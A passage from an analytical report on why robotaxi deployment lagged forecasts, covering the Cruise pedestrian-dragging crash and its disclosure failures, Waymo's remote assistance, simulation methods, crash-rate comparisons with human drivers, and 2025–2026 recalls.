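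Under the fault-removal model, if the public demanded one more nine than the forecasters had planned for, a fleet whose total mileage doubled every year would need roughly another 3.3 years with an even spread of hazards, or 6.6 years with the heavier spread. Misjudging the public's standard could therefore explain a long delay, provided the cars had already matched human drivers.

Ford did not think driverless cars had matched human drivers. In October 2022 it closed Argo AI, the driverless-car company it owned with Volkswagen. MarketBeat's *Ford Motor Q3 2022 Earnings Call Transcript* (2022) records Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, saying that driving more safely than a human in complex cities would still take breakthroughs in neural networks. Being held to a stricter safety standard than human drivers can't have been Argo's main obstacle if its cars had yet to drive as safely as humans.

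Regulators were also fairly permissive. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission let Cruise and Waymo operate throughout San Francisco at all hours, without insisting on statistical proof of safety. By that autumn Cruise had driven about five million miles, less than 2 percent of the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation for deaths. Authorities did react more strongly to a single bad crash than they would have to a human driver's, with good reason, because a software fault is present in every car that runs the software, while one person's mistake is little evidence about other drivers.

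### Methods that were not ready

A third explanation is that the software of 2015 could not handle even ordinary city driving, and the forecasts depended on methods that did not exist yet. If this is right, driverless cars should have failed in common situations at first, then improved rapidly in both common and rare ones once better methods arrived.

The early part of the prediction holds up well. In a 2016 interview that he reprinted in 2023, Marcus cited a report that one of the Google team's great triumphs of late 2015 was getting its cars to recognise leaves, which are common on roads. Two years later, Waymo still described merging and unprotected left turns as difficult.

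Farley's list of missing breakthroughs in 2022 also included cheap, reliable sensors and software that could run on a small computer without draining an electric car's battery. But Waymo had opened its passenger service in the Phoenix suburbs two years before he spoke, so driving there didn't require everything on his list. His remark about neural networks concerned complex urban driving, where Argo was trying to build a business.

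Inadequate methods could explain all of the five years between Urmson's 2015 talk and the first public service, but this explanation is hard to tell apart from the long tail. If a better method fixed the shared cause of many rare hazards, engineers could describe the improvement as a solution to edge cases or as a switch to a method that worked. Separating the two would require knowing whether failures in ordinary traffic fell at the same time as failures in rare situations, and California's disengagement categories don't record that. Waymo did later rely more on learned software, but it had already begun its driverless service.

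### The cost of running a service

A driverless car service may lose money even if its cars drive well. If cost was the obstacle, companies would probably have been able to run small services but unwilling to expand them, and those that left the industry would probably have given financial reasons.

Uber left first, selling its self-driving unit to Aurora in December 2020, two months after Waymo opened to the public. Smart Cities Dive (2020) reports that Uber agreed to invest $400 million in Aurora and that Aurora took on the unit's 1,200 staff. Chapman and Hull (2020), in *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora*, put Aurora's value after the deal at $10 billion and the combined stake of Uber and the unit's employees and investors at 40 percent, or $4 billion. Subtracting Uber's $400 million gives a value of about $3.6 billion for the unit, half the valuation at which Toyota and its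 partners had invested.

Ford was more explicit about why it closed Argo. Farley told analysts that the industry had spent more than $100 billion on Level 4 driving and no one had found a profitable business model at scale. Besides the cars, a company would have to pay for depots, detailed maps and a second fleet with human drivers for bad weather. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and moved several hundred of Argo's engineers to driver assistance, which it could sell sooner. Its finance chief, John Lawler, thought a meaningful robotaxi business was more than five years away, which meant after October 2027, at least six years later than Ford's original date.

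Ford held $32 billion in cash, though, and Lawler said capital was not the constraint. Doug Field, who led its advanced technology, was more concerned about where to use scarce engineers. Fortune (2022) reported that Ford's decision led Volkswagen to leave too. Argo's closure therefore mostly reflects one owner's judgement about returns and is weak evidence of what its cars could do.

GM persisted for longer. It had put more than $10 billion into Cruise since 2016, according to CarSifu's *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). That is over $10 million for each of the 950 vehicles in Cruise's 2023 recall, though much of the money presumably went on development. With 20,000 cars, it would be about $500,000 each. A small fleet can't recover costs like these, and a company has little reason to build a large one until the software works.

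Cost is therefore a good explanation for the shortage of cars, but it doesn't explain well why the first service was late, since that service needed only a small fleet, which Google could easily afford. Cost also depends partly on the long tail of rare situations. Cruise employed remote assistants in Arizona and teams in San Francisco to recover stranded cars, and it would have needed fewer of both if its software had handled more situations.

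### Regulation and lost trust

The last alternative explanation is that the cars were ready, but companies had to wait for permission or for the public to forgive an accident. There is little sign of this for most of the forecasts. Cruise ran driverless rides in San Francisco from September 2021, began charging for them in June 2022 and obtained permits for Phoenix that September. Farley didn't blame regulators when he explained Argo's closure, and neither did GM when it gave up on robotaxis.

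Cruise lost its permission to operate only in 2023, years after most of the deadlines had passed. The authorities were already uneasy about its cars blocking emergency crews and traffic. A week after the August approval, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, injuring a passenger, and the DMV asked the company to scale back. On the night of 2 October, a Cruise car with nobody on board ran over a pedestrian.

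### The Cruise collision

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs a timeline from reports that Cruise commissioned. The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both accelerated across the junction towards a crosswalk on the far side. The woman then entered the crosswalk against the pedestrian signal.

| Seconds from impact | The woman | The Cruise car |
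|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | Steps into the crosswalk | Approaches at 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | Leaves the Cruise car's lane | Has sped up to 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | Stops in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic | Keeps accelerating |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Continues at 17.6 mph |
| −0.8 | Enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | Does not brake |
| −0.25 | In front of the car | Software orders braking and steering at 19.1 mph |
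| 0 | The car hits her, and a front wheel runs over her | Travelling at 18.6 mph |
| 1.8 | Under the car | Stops, then starts moving again a twentieth of a second later |
| 5.8 | Dragged along the road | Software responds to a slipping wheel by slowing the car |
| 8.8 | Trapped, about 20 feet further on | Stops for good |

She survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

Several parts of the software failed. The car sped up while the woman was in its lane because a machine-learning system predicted that she would be gone in time, so learned methods had not removed this kind of mistake. The software calculated paths for her and the Nissan that could meet, but did not account for a possible collision between them. After tracking her for more than 30 seconds, it lost her and braked only for an unidentified obstacle. The car would have avoided her completely if it had braked as soon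 as she entered the lane.

The software then classified the collision as a side impact, so the car started to pull over out of traffic, as programmed. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software did not recognise that anyone was under the car. The car could have dragged her up to 100 feet if the wheel had not slipped. Remote assistants connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving by then. Koopman suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking streets may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over so quickly.

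The engineering firm that Cruise hired thought a reasonable driver could not have reacted fast enough to avoid the first impact, although some drivers would have braked or swerved. But it accepted that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking. In the dragging, therefore, the car did worse than an ordinary human driver would have.

Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, called the event an "edge case" when engineers asked whether to ground the fleet. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles was between 5 and 39 percent, so either Cruise was somewhat unlucky or the estimate was too low.

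Engineers could require the car to stay still after hitting a possible pedestrian until a person has checked. They would not have to foresee a woman being thrown from one lane into another to write that rule, and it would also cover many other collisions that nobody has imagined. Within a month Cruise had an update that would have kept the car stationary that night and so prevented the dragging, but the company did not say in the recall report that the update would have prevented the first impact. NHTSA had also received two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and found two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

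### What Cruise told the authorities

The institutional failure began that night, when Cruise classified the crash as minor. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, and a bystander alerted them instead. An investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, published by Cruise (2024), found that an engineer told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 the next morning. More than 100 employees knew about it before the company met with officials that day.

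Senior Cruise staff were preoccupied with correcting news reports that left out the Nissan. They showed journalists a video that omitted the dragging, and the press team kept saying that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. In meetings with NHTSA and the DMV, employees tried to play a full 45-second video over a poor internet connection but did not mention the dragging. They did discuss it with San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA one day and ten days after the crash also left out the dragging.

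The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars might not respond safely in incidents involving pedestrians and that Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Vogt resigned and that the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff.

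Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that anyone had set out to mislead them. Its clients were Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) noted that the firm's report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. The finding on intent is also hard to reconcile with Cruise's later admission. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company accepted responsibility in November 2024 for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

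Koopman considers Cruise's poor disclosure, more than the crash itself, arguably the main reason it had to shut down its operations. That is plausible, since the software update took only weeks, but the DMV's first ground for the suspension concerned only safety and might have been enough by itself. On 10 December 2024, less than 14 months after the suspension, GM ended its funding for robotaxis. GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. Regulation and lost trust therefore halted Cruise's driverless service for about a year before GM's decision made the halt permanent.

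### Companies on the same roads

Cruise and Waymo received the same approval for the same city in August 2023, and had reported almost identical disengagement rates in 2020. Uber and Waymo had both tested in the Phoenix suburbs. If rare driving situations alone had determined the outcome, companies driving on the same streets should have had similar results.

| Company | Work under way by | Driverless rides | Outcome |
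|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2009, as Google's project | Open to the public from October 2020 | Still in service |
| Cruise | 2013 | From September 2021, paid from June 2022 | GM ended funding in December 2024 |
| Uber | 2016 | None for the public | Sold to Aurora in December 2020 |
| Argo AI | 2017 | None for the public | Closed in October 2022 |

Part of the difference between the companies is how long their owners were willing to wait. Waymo needed about 11 years to reach a public driverless service, and Cruise needed eight to begin driverless rides. Ford closed Argo five years after investing in it, and Uber sold its self-driving unit after a similarly short time. Google's project, which became Waymo, was still six years from a public driverless service when it was five years old in 2014, so Argo's record doesn't show that its engineers were doing worse.

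Cruise is different because it was already carrying passengers in a dense city. Koopman argues that it removed its safety drivers too early, for business and publicity reasons, and that a driver on board could have prevented the dragging. Cruise decided when to launch, and the number of rare situations on San Francisco's streets did not force that decision.

The long tail may still have contributed to the difference between Cruise and Waymo. Waymo's software may have had fewer underlying faults, which the companies' similar disengagement rates would not reveal. But GM mentioned a competitive market, which is hard to reconcile with an obstacle that stopped everyone. If no company could build a working service, GM would have had no competition to worry about.

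## How driverless service began before every situation was handled, 2020 to 2026

When Waymo opened its service to the public in October 2020, its cars handled some situations badly, and they still do. A company can carry passengers despite this if its cars seldom encounter those situations, or if encountering one delays the car instead of causing a crash. Waymo and its rivals have relied on small operating domains, detailed maps, safe stops and remote assistance to achieve this. They have also used simulation and learned software to reduce the number of situations their cars handle badly.

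### Small domains and detailed maps

Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways from 2021 to 2024, according to *Rise of the machines* (2026), a study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. The cars also drove mostly on slow streets. Nearly half of their crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with about 8 percent of human drivers' crashes in the same urban areas. However, the speed limit was missing from the data for almost a quarter of the human crashes.

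Bishop and Bloomfield's bound gives an idea of how much a small driving domain helps. If a company avoids nine in ten hazard types by staying away from freeways, snow and unfamiliar suburbs, the bound falls tenfold, as much as it would if the company drove ten times as far.

A company that limits where its driverless cars operate gives up fares elsewhere, and when it expands, its cars face the hazards it had avoided. Years of city driving do not make a hazard found only on freeways any less dangerous on a car's first day there. In August 2026, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* reported that Waymo's expansion kept exposing its cars to situations they weren't prepared for.

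Detailed maps make the remaining domain easier. Before opening a service, Waymo's staff drive the streets and record the lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights. The car works out its position by matching its lidar measurements to the map, and the recognition software can be used mainly to detect whatever moves or has changed. If the map includes a traffic light at a junction, for example, the software only has to find the light and identify its colour, and failing to detect it is a reason for caution. But staff have to map every street and keep the maps current, because roadworks can make them wrong overnight.

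### Stopping when unsure

A car that detects a situation it can't handle can slow down, wait or pull over, as Koopman recommended in 2018. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks have to stay safe even if no remote assistant answers their request for help, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Waymo's reply to the same request for information, published with Interiano's, describes cars that look for a place to pull over if they lose their connection.

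Stopping can also be dangerous. Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian because its software made it pull over after a collision. A stationary car can also block a fire engine. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

There is no sign that cautious stops make rear-end crashes much more common. Teoh and colleagues counted 13 two-vehicle crashes in which someone rear-ended a driverless Waymo and two in which the Waymo hit the vehicle ahead. Per mile, other drivers rear-ended Waymos 40 percent less often than they rear-ended human-driven vehicles. With so few crashes, the true difference could be anywhere from 65 percent less often to 3 percent more often.

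### Remote assistance

When a Waymo car's software can't interpret a scene with confidence, it requests help from a pool of remote assistants, then determines whether to follow their advice. The exchange usually lasts seconds. The car keeps driving in the meantime, and Waymo reports that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an assistant answers.

In February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Each week the cars drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides. That is one agent for every 43 cars. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or at most 1.8 minutes per ride. A human taxi driver works for the whole ride, so the saving in labour is large even if the agents are never idle.

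All seven companies questioned by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey for *Remote Back Seat Operators* refused to disclose how often their cars ask for help. Waymo said only that improvements to its software had "materially reduced" requests per mile. The staffing figures set a loose upper limit on how many requests agents answer. If each answer took 30 seconds and the agents never paused, they could handle about 3.5 requests per ride. The real number must be lower, but the public figures don't show whether a car needs an answer on every ride or once every fifty rides.

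The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. How often a car needs help doesn't affect its SAE level, but it does affect costs and helps indicate how many rare situations the software can handle. At February's ratio, a fleet of 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty at once, or roughly 2,000 employees working 40-hour weeks. Waymo expects to need fewer as requests per mile fall.

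About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. The typical one-way delay is 250 milliseconds from there and 150 from its American centres. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Such a delay matters less for Waymo's agents because they don't steer or brake. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. It told the senator that an operator can take control of a car moving at 2 mph or less and drive it at up to 10 mph.

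A remote assistant's advice can still be wrong. The senator's office describes a case in which an assistant gave a Waymo incorrect information, and the car then illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. The car could reject bad advice, but it failed to detect the error.

Remote assistance is also useless in an emergency that lasts one or two seconds, and Waymo does not intend it for avoiding collisions. It can resolve a confusing situation after a short delay, but only when the software detects that it needs help and has time to request it. It may therefore help with a mattress lying in the road ahead, but not with one falling off the van in front, because there is too little time.

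### Rehearsing rare events

Simulation lets engineers work on hazards that a fleet rarely encounters. The simplest method, copying ordinary traffic, wastes most of the computing on uneventful driving. *Importance sampling* makes dangerous events more common in the simulation, then corrects the result for how often they actually happen.

Suppose a car ahead brakes violently in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the software being tested crashes in one of every 100 such cases and never otherwise. The crash rate is then one per million encounters. To estimate it with a typical error of 10 percent, engineers need about 100 simulated crashes, which would take about 100 million ordinary encounters.

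Importance sampling requires only 20,000 encounters. The car ahead brakes violently in half of them, 5,000 times as often as in real life, so each crash is counted as one five-thousandth of a crash. The 10,000 violent stops produce about 100 crashes, which count as 0.02. Dividing 0.02 by 20,000 encounters gives the correct rate of one crash per million encounters.

The engineers have to know which event to make common and how common it really is. If violent braking happens three times as often as they think, the true crash rate is three times their estimate. A hazard they haven't thought of can distort the estimate more. Suppose that one in a million vehicles ahead drops a mattress, and the software always hits it. This raises the true crash rate from one to two per million. If each test simulates 20,000 encounters and the mattress keeps its natural frequency, it appears in only about 2 percent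 of tests. The other 98 percent miss half of the crash risk.

Engineers can also choose events from crash records. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Software that doesn't speed or drink will not repeat many human mistakes, so the first result is less impressive than it sounds. Replacing the other driver is a harder test because the danger came from somebody else. Neither result covers mistakes that only software makes, such as treating a pedestrian trapped under the car as a side impact.

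A program trained on recordings of traffic can generate scenes that no car in the fleet has met. It can place a fallen tree on a Phoenix street, for example, and calculate what the cameras and lidar would measure. The driving software can then practise on these scenes. But engineers can't learn from them how often such scenes occur on real roads, and if the generated tree differs subtly from a real one, the software may learn to recognise only the generated version.

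### Learned software and new cities

Large learned models could reduce the number of unhandled rare situations much faster than individual fixes. Uber's test software depended on giving each object the right label, but a model trained on a huge variety of scenes can respond to an unfamiliar object by its resemblance to many others. Even if its training included no sofas in the road, it may still treat one as a solid object to steer around. In the fault-removal model, better training could remove a cause shared by thousands of hazard types. However, engineers find it harder to trace a learned model's mistakes, and retraining can disrupt behaviour that used to be correct.

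If what the cars learn applies widely, Waymo should need less time in each new city. The table gives the year by which testing or preparation was under way and the year driverless service began. The service dates for the first four cities come from IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), and the mileage from Teoh and colleagues.

| City | Testing or preparation under way by | Driverless service began | Gap | Driverless miles in first year | In second year |
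|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2016 | 2020 | About 4 years | 74,000 | 328,000 |
| San Francisco | 2009, in the wider Bay Area | 2022 | About 13 years | 70,000 | 2.46 million |
| Los Angeles | 2022 | 2023 | About 1 year | 140,000 | 5.03 million |
| Austin | 2015, and again in 2023 | 2024 | 9 years, or 1 from the return | 555,000 | After the study |
| Tampa | November 2025 | September 2026 | About 10 months | After the study | After the study |

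The gap shrank from years to months, and second-year mileage was 15 times as high in Los Angeles as in Phoenix. Transfer would produce both changes, but they are weak evidence for it. Google was testing in the Bay Area and Austin long before it had a service to launch. Waymo also had more cars, money and experience with regulators by the time it reached the later cities, and it could choose places that suited its software.

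Crash rates in a new city are a better test of whether most hazards are local. Waymo's cars had driven 8.6 million driverless miles in Atlanta by June 2026, less than a tenth of their mileage in Phoenix. Waymo reports 0.81 injury crashes per million miles in Atlanta, compared with 0.56 in Phoenix and 0.86 in Los Angeles. If most hazards were local, Atlanta's rate should have been much higher. But that rate is based on only about seven crashes, and Waymo tested in the city before removing the drivers. The comparison also doesn't show how much learned models contributed, as opposed to maps, simulation or better sensors.

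### Operators in 2026

Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Herger (2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*. In October the company added nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas, including Los Angeles and Nashville (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). In Denver the cars will also face a snowy winter, unlike in the cities covered by Waymo's crash statistics.

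Waymo's fleet had about 4,000 cars in October 2026. The company aims for 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026), which cites the news site Semafor. If it reaches 20,000 by then, it will be five years behind the 2018 Jaguar plan for a fleet of that size.

Tesla told Senator Markey in March 2026 that it had run a "fully autonomous" ride service in Austin since June 2025. But its cars still carried safety monitors in December 2025, so the service was not driverless when it began. Tesla says its software can handle common and uncommon situations without remote help, but it has not published the mileage needed to check this. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily releases its driverless mileage.

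Amazon's Zoox runs purpose-built robotaxis. In March 2026 it was operating under a federal exemption for demonstrations, and its remote staff could suggest a path to a vehicle but not drive it. Teoh and colleagues found ten Zoox crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a person might have reported to the police. None happened in driverless operation, so they are weak evidence about the present service.

Chinese companies have fleets roughly comparable in size to Waymo's. Baidu had more than 2,000 robotaxis in August 2025, and WeRide had 1,600 autonomous vehicles later that year, according to Caixin Global (2025). Pony.ai had 1,975 robotaxis at the end of June 2026 and took $12.1 million in robotaxi revenue that quarter, according to AutoTechInsight's *Pony.ai reports second-quarter robo-taxi revenue up 691.2% to $12.1 million*. That is about $67 per car per day, or somewhat more if many of the cars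 joined late in the quarter. Several companies have therefore moved beyond small trials, but only Waymo has a public record detailed enough to compare with that of human drivers.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. Waymo calculates that they had 95 percent fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82 percent fewer involving any injury.

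Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA and includes them regardless of fault. For the human benchmark, it starts with police-reported crashes in the same counties, leaves out freeways and counts the vehicles involved. It then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and adjusts the injury benchmark for the 32 percent of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to police.

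The 95 percent figure is based on only three serious Waymo crashes, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. Human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Even if that benchmark is exact, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent because of chance. Waymo also records a crash's severity as "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time, and with so few crashes, a few missing reports could noticeably change the total.

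The result for all injuries is more solid, with about 182 crashes instead of 1,023. The reduction was 96 percent for collisions between vehicles at intersections but only 48 percent for front-to-rear collisions, which made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan, told Waymo (2026) that consistent results across locations strengthened the conclusions and that the intersection results were particularly positive.

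### The insurers' study

Teoh and colleagues adjusted for the difference in crash reporting by removing robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported, rather than increasing the human figure to include unreported crashes.

The researchers began with 1,692 records that companies had filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. Many described the same event, so they merged the records into 977 incidents. They then removed incidents that happened off public roads, were not crashes or did not involve automated driving, and two that lacked a usable description. They read the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they kept doubtful cases, which raises the robotaxis' crash count. In all, 159 crashes met the standard, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymos.

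Over about 50 million miles, driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The next table shows the results by city alongside Waymo's own figures for injury crashes.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo's count, any injury | Human benchmark used by Waymo | IIHS count, police-reportable | Human benchmark used by IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
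| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All areas studied | 0.67 | 3.77 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Austin's poor result in the IIHS study comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles. The true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, so this result is no evidence that Waymo was worse than human drivers there. Waymo's later record in the city covers 21 million miles and is much better.

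The San Francisco results are harder to explain. The IIHS study found only 35 percent fewer crashes there, while Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes. The gap is partly because the IIHS figure includes crashes without injuries. But Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is also about five times as high, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles compared with 1.27 in the IIHS study.

Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes explains some of the gap. If police miss 32 percent of injury crashes, the actual number is 1.47 times the reported number. Multiplying the IIHS benchmarks for Phoenix and Los Angeles by 1.47 gives 1.96 and 2.54, almost exactly Waymo's figures. For San Francisco it gives only 1.87. Most of the remaining gap is probably because the IIHS benchmark covers an urban area that includes Oakland, whereas Waymo's covers San Francisco and gives extra weight to the busy districts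 where its cars drive.

Waymo's approach is better in principle, since a car that drives downtown should be compared with humans who drive downtown. But the size of Waymo's advantage in San Francisco depends heavily on that weighting. Against the IIHS injury benchmark, adjusted for unreported crashes, Waymo's current rate of 0.67 would be 64 percent, instead of 90 percent, lower than the human rate. The IIHS benchmark also has a weakness, since it relies on an official estimate of human mileage in the San Francisco area that jumped by more than a quarter in 2024, possibly because of a data error.

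Both comparisons have other weaknesses. Nearly half of the driverless Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. This makes the injury rates look better than the driving was, although it can't explain why Waymo finds an equally large reduction in crashes that set off an airbag. Human averages also include drunk and distracted drivers, so beating them doesn't show that a car drives as well as a sober, attentive person. Neither study covers freeways, and the IIHS researchers had to rely on Waymo for its mileage.

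The IIHS data also help explain why Cruise and Waymo fared so differently on the same streets. In the roughly five million miles they had driven by autumn 2023, Cruise's driverless cars had 41 crashes that a human driver might have reported, or about eight per million miles. Waymo's rate in San Francisco that year was 2.4 per million miles, based on six crashes. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that Cruise's cars crashed more often, even though the two companies had reported nearly identical disengagement rates in 2020.

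### Mileage and the next tenfold

Waymo's mileage limits how many rare hazards its cars can encounter and how precisely anyone can measure the cars' safety. The cumulative total has grown as follows.

| End of | Total rider-only miles | Added during the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 127 million | |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 43.7 million |
| March 2026 | 220.6 million | 49.9 million |
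| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 50.7 million |

The number of miles added rose by 14 percent in the first quarter of 2026 but by less than 2 percent in the second, so the total grew nearly linearly in the first half of the year. The series slightly understates the total because it covers only Phoenix, the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. But Waymo reported driving more than four million miles a week in both February and June, which also suggests that growth had slowed.

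At 50.7 million miles a quarter, the fleet would need about 12 years to reach 2.7 billion miles, ten times its June total. The previous tenfold increase took about two years, since the total was around 10 million at the end of 2023 and 50 million a year later. Under the 1/t law, the fleet would therefore reach the next nine of reliability in 2038. With the heavier spread of hazards, it would take more than a century.

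If each car keeps driving about 69,000 miles a year, the rate in February, and Waymo meets its targets of 8,000 and 20,000 cars, the fleet's total will pass 2.7 billion miles around the end of 2028. How soon Waymo reaches this next tenfold increase therefore depends mainly on whether it can build and operate the cars. The cars will also drive more of their miles in new places, which will reveal new hazards sooner but make the failure rate less likely to fall smoothly.

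The June total was also within a week's driving of the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock's test requires. Reaching that distance is not enough to pass. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes through 2024, but Waymo's later figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't show whether anyone was killed. If one of the three serious crashes killed somebody, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo has also changed its software many times over the miles counted, and the human death rate in the calculation includes rural roads and freeways.

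The result is different with a benchmark from Waymo's own cities. In the IIHS data, human-driven vehicles there were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles away from freeways, or one every 45 million miles. At that rate, human-driven vehicles would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. Waymo would pass the test after 136 million miles with no fatal crashes, 215 million with one, or about 286 million with two. By June 2026 it had driven far enough to pass with one fatal crash but not with two.

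Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test deaths separately in the areas where it operates. The slower streets where it drives may have fewer fatal crashes than the IIHS average, which would make these distances longer. The count also includes deaths regardless of fault, so one speeding driver who hits a stopped Waymo could change the result.

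## The rare situations that remained in 2025 and 2026

Waymo's crash statistics leave out mistakes that end without a collision. In 2025 and 2026, its cars drove past stopped school buses, into closed freeway lanes and towards floodwater. Waymo reported these faults to NHTSA as recalls, which are a manufacturer's formal notices of a safety defect and its remedy. Waymo owns all the affected cars, so the remedy is usually new software or a limit on where they drive, and no car has to go back to a workshop.

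| Recall | Cars | What the cars did | Remedy | Whether it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past stopped school buses | New software | NHTSA is investigating later incidents |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for a flooded lane but did not stop | Limits on when and where they drive | Final remedy outstanding in May |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into freeway roadworks | New software | No, 11 more entries in October and November |
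| November 2026 | 4,488 | Drove into closed freeway lanes | No driverless freeway trips | Final remedy outstanding |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped for a police officer | New software | Too early to judge |

### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars stopped or began to stop, but some set off again too early. The software was supposed to keep the car still for a school bus, but also to move it out of the way of any bus it might be blocking. When the software calculated that the waiting car was in the way, the car drove on.

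Waymo's cars had not made this mistake before a software release dated 20 August 2025, although the feature for clearing the way was older. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do, and it reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it while the stop arm was still out. Engineers identified the cause in October, after noticing that cars were passing buses more often. Between 5 and 17 November Waymo updated every affected car so that staying put took priority over clearing the way. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

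NHTSA doubts that the update was enough. On 6 November 2026 it opened a recall query, an investigation of whether a recall's remedy worked, into 2,895 Waymo cars. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the agency identified "a large number of reported incidents", most of them after 17 November 2025. The total is not public. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but incidents could still be happening, because a car gets a citation only if somebody catches it.

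"A majority" of incidents coming after the update is also compatible with a large improvement. The faulty release was on the road for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and NHTSA opened its query nearly a year later. If the agency's count covers that whole time and half the incidents came after the update, the number of incidents per week fell by about 80 percent. If 85 percent came after the update, the weekly number did not fall.

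Some of the later incidents may have had other causes. In a 2025 request for information, NHTSA asked Waymo about any car that passed a school bus that had its stop arm out or was preparing to load or unload children, doing so, or finishing. That request covers much more than the fault in the recall, which affected cars that had already slowed or stopped. It would include the Waymo that passed a bus on a remote assistant's mistaken advice, which no change to the priority rule could have prevented. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that the query will examine both the remedy and the causes of the later incidents. NHTSA has not reached a finding.

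### Closed freeway lanes

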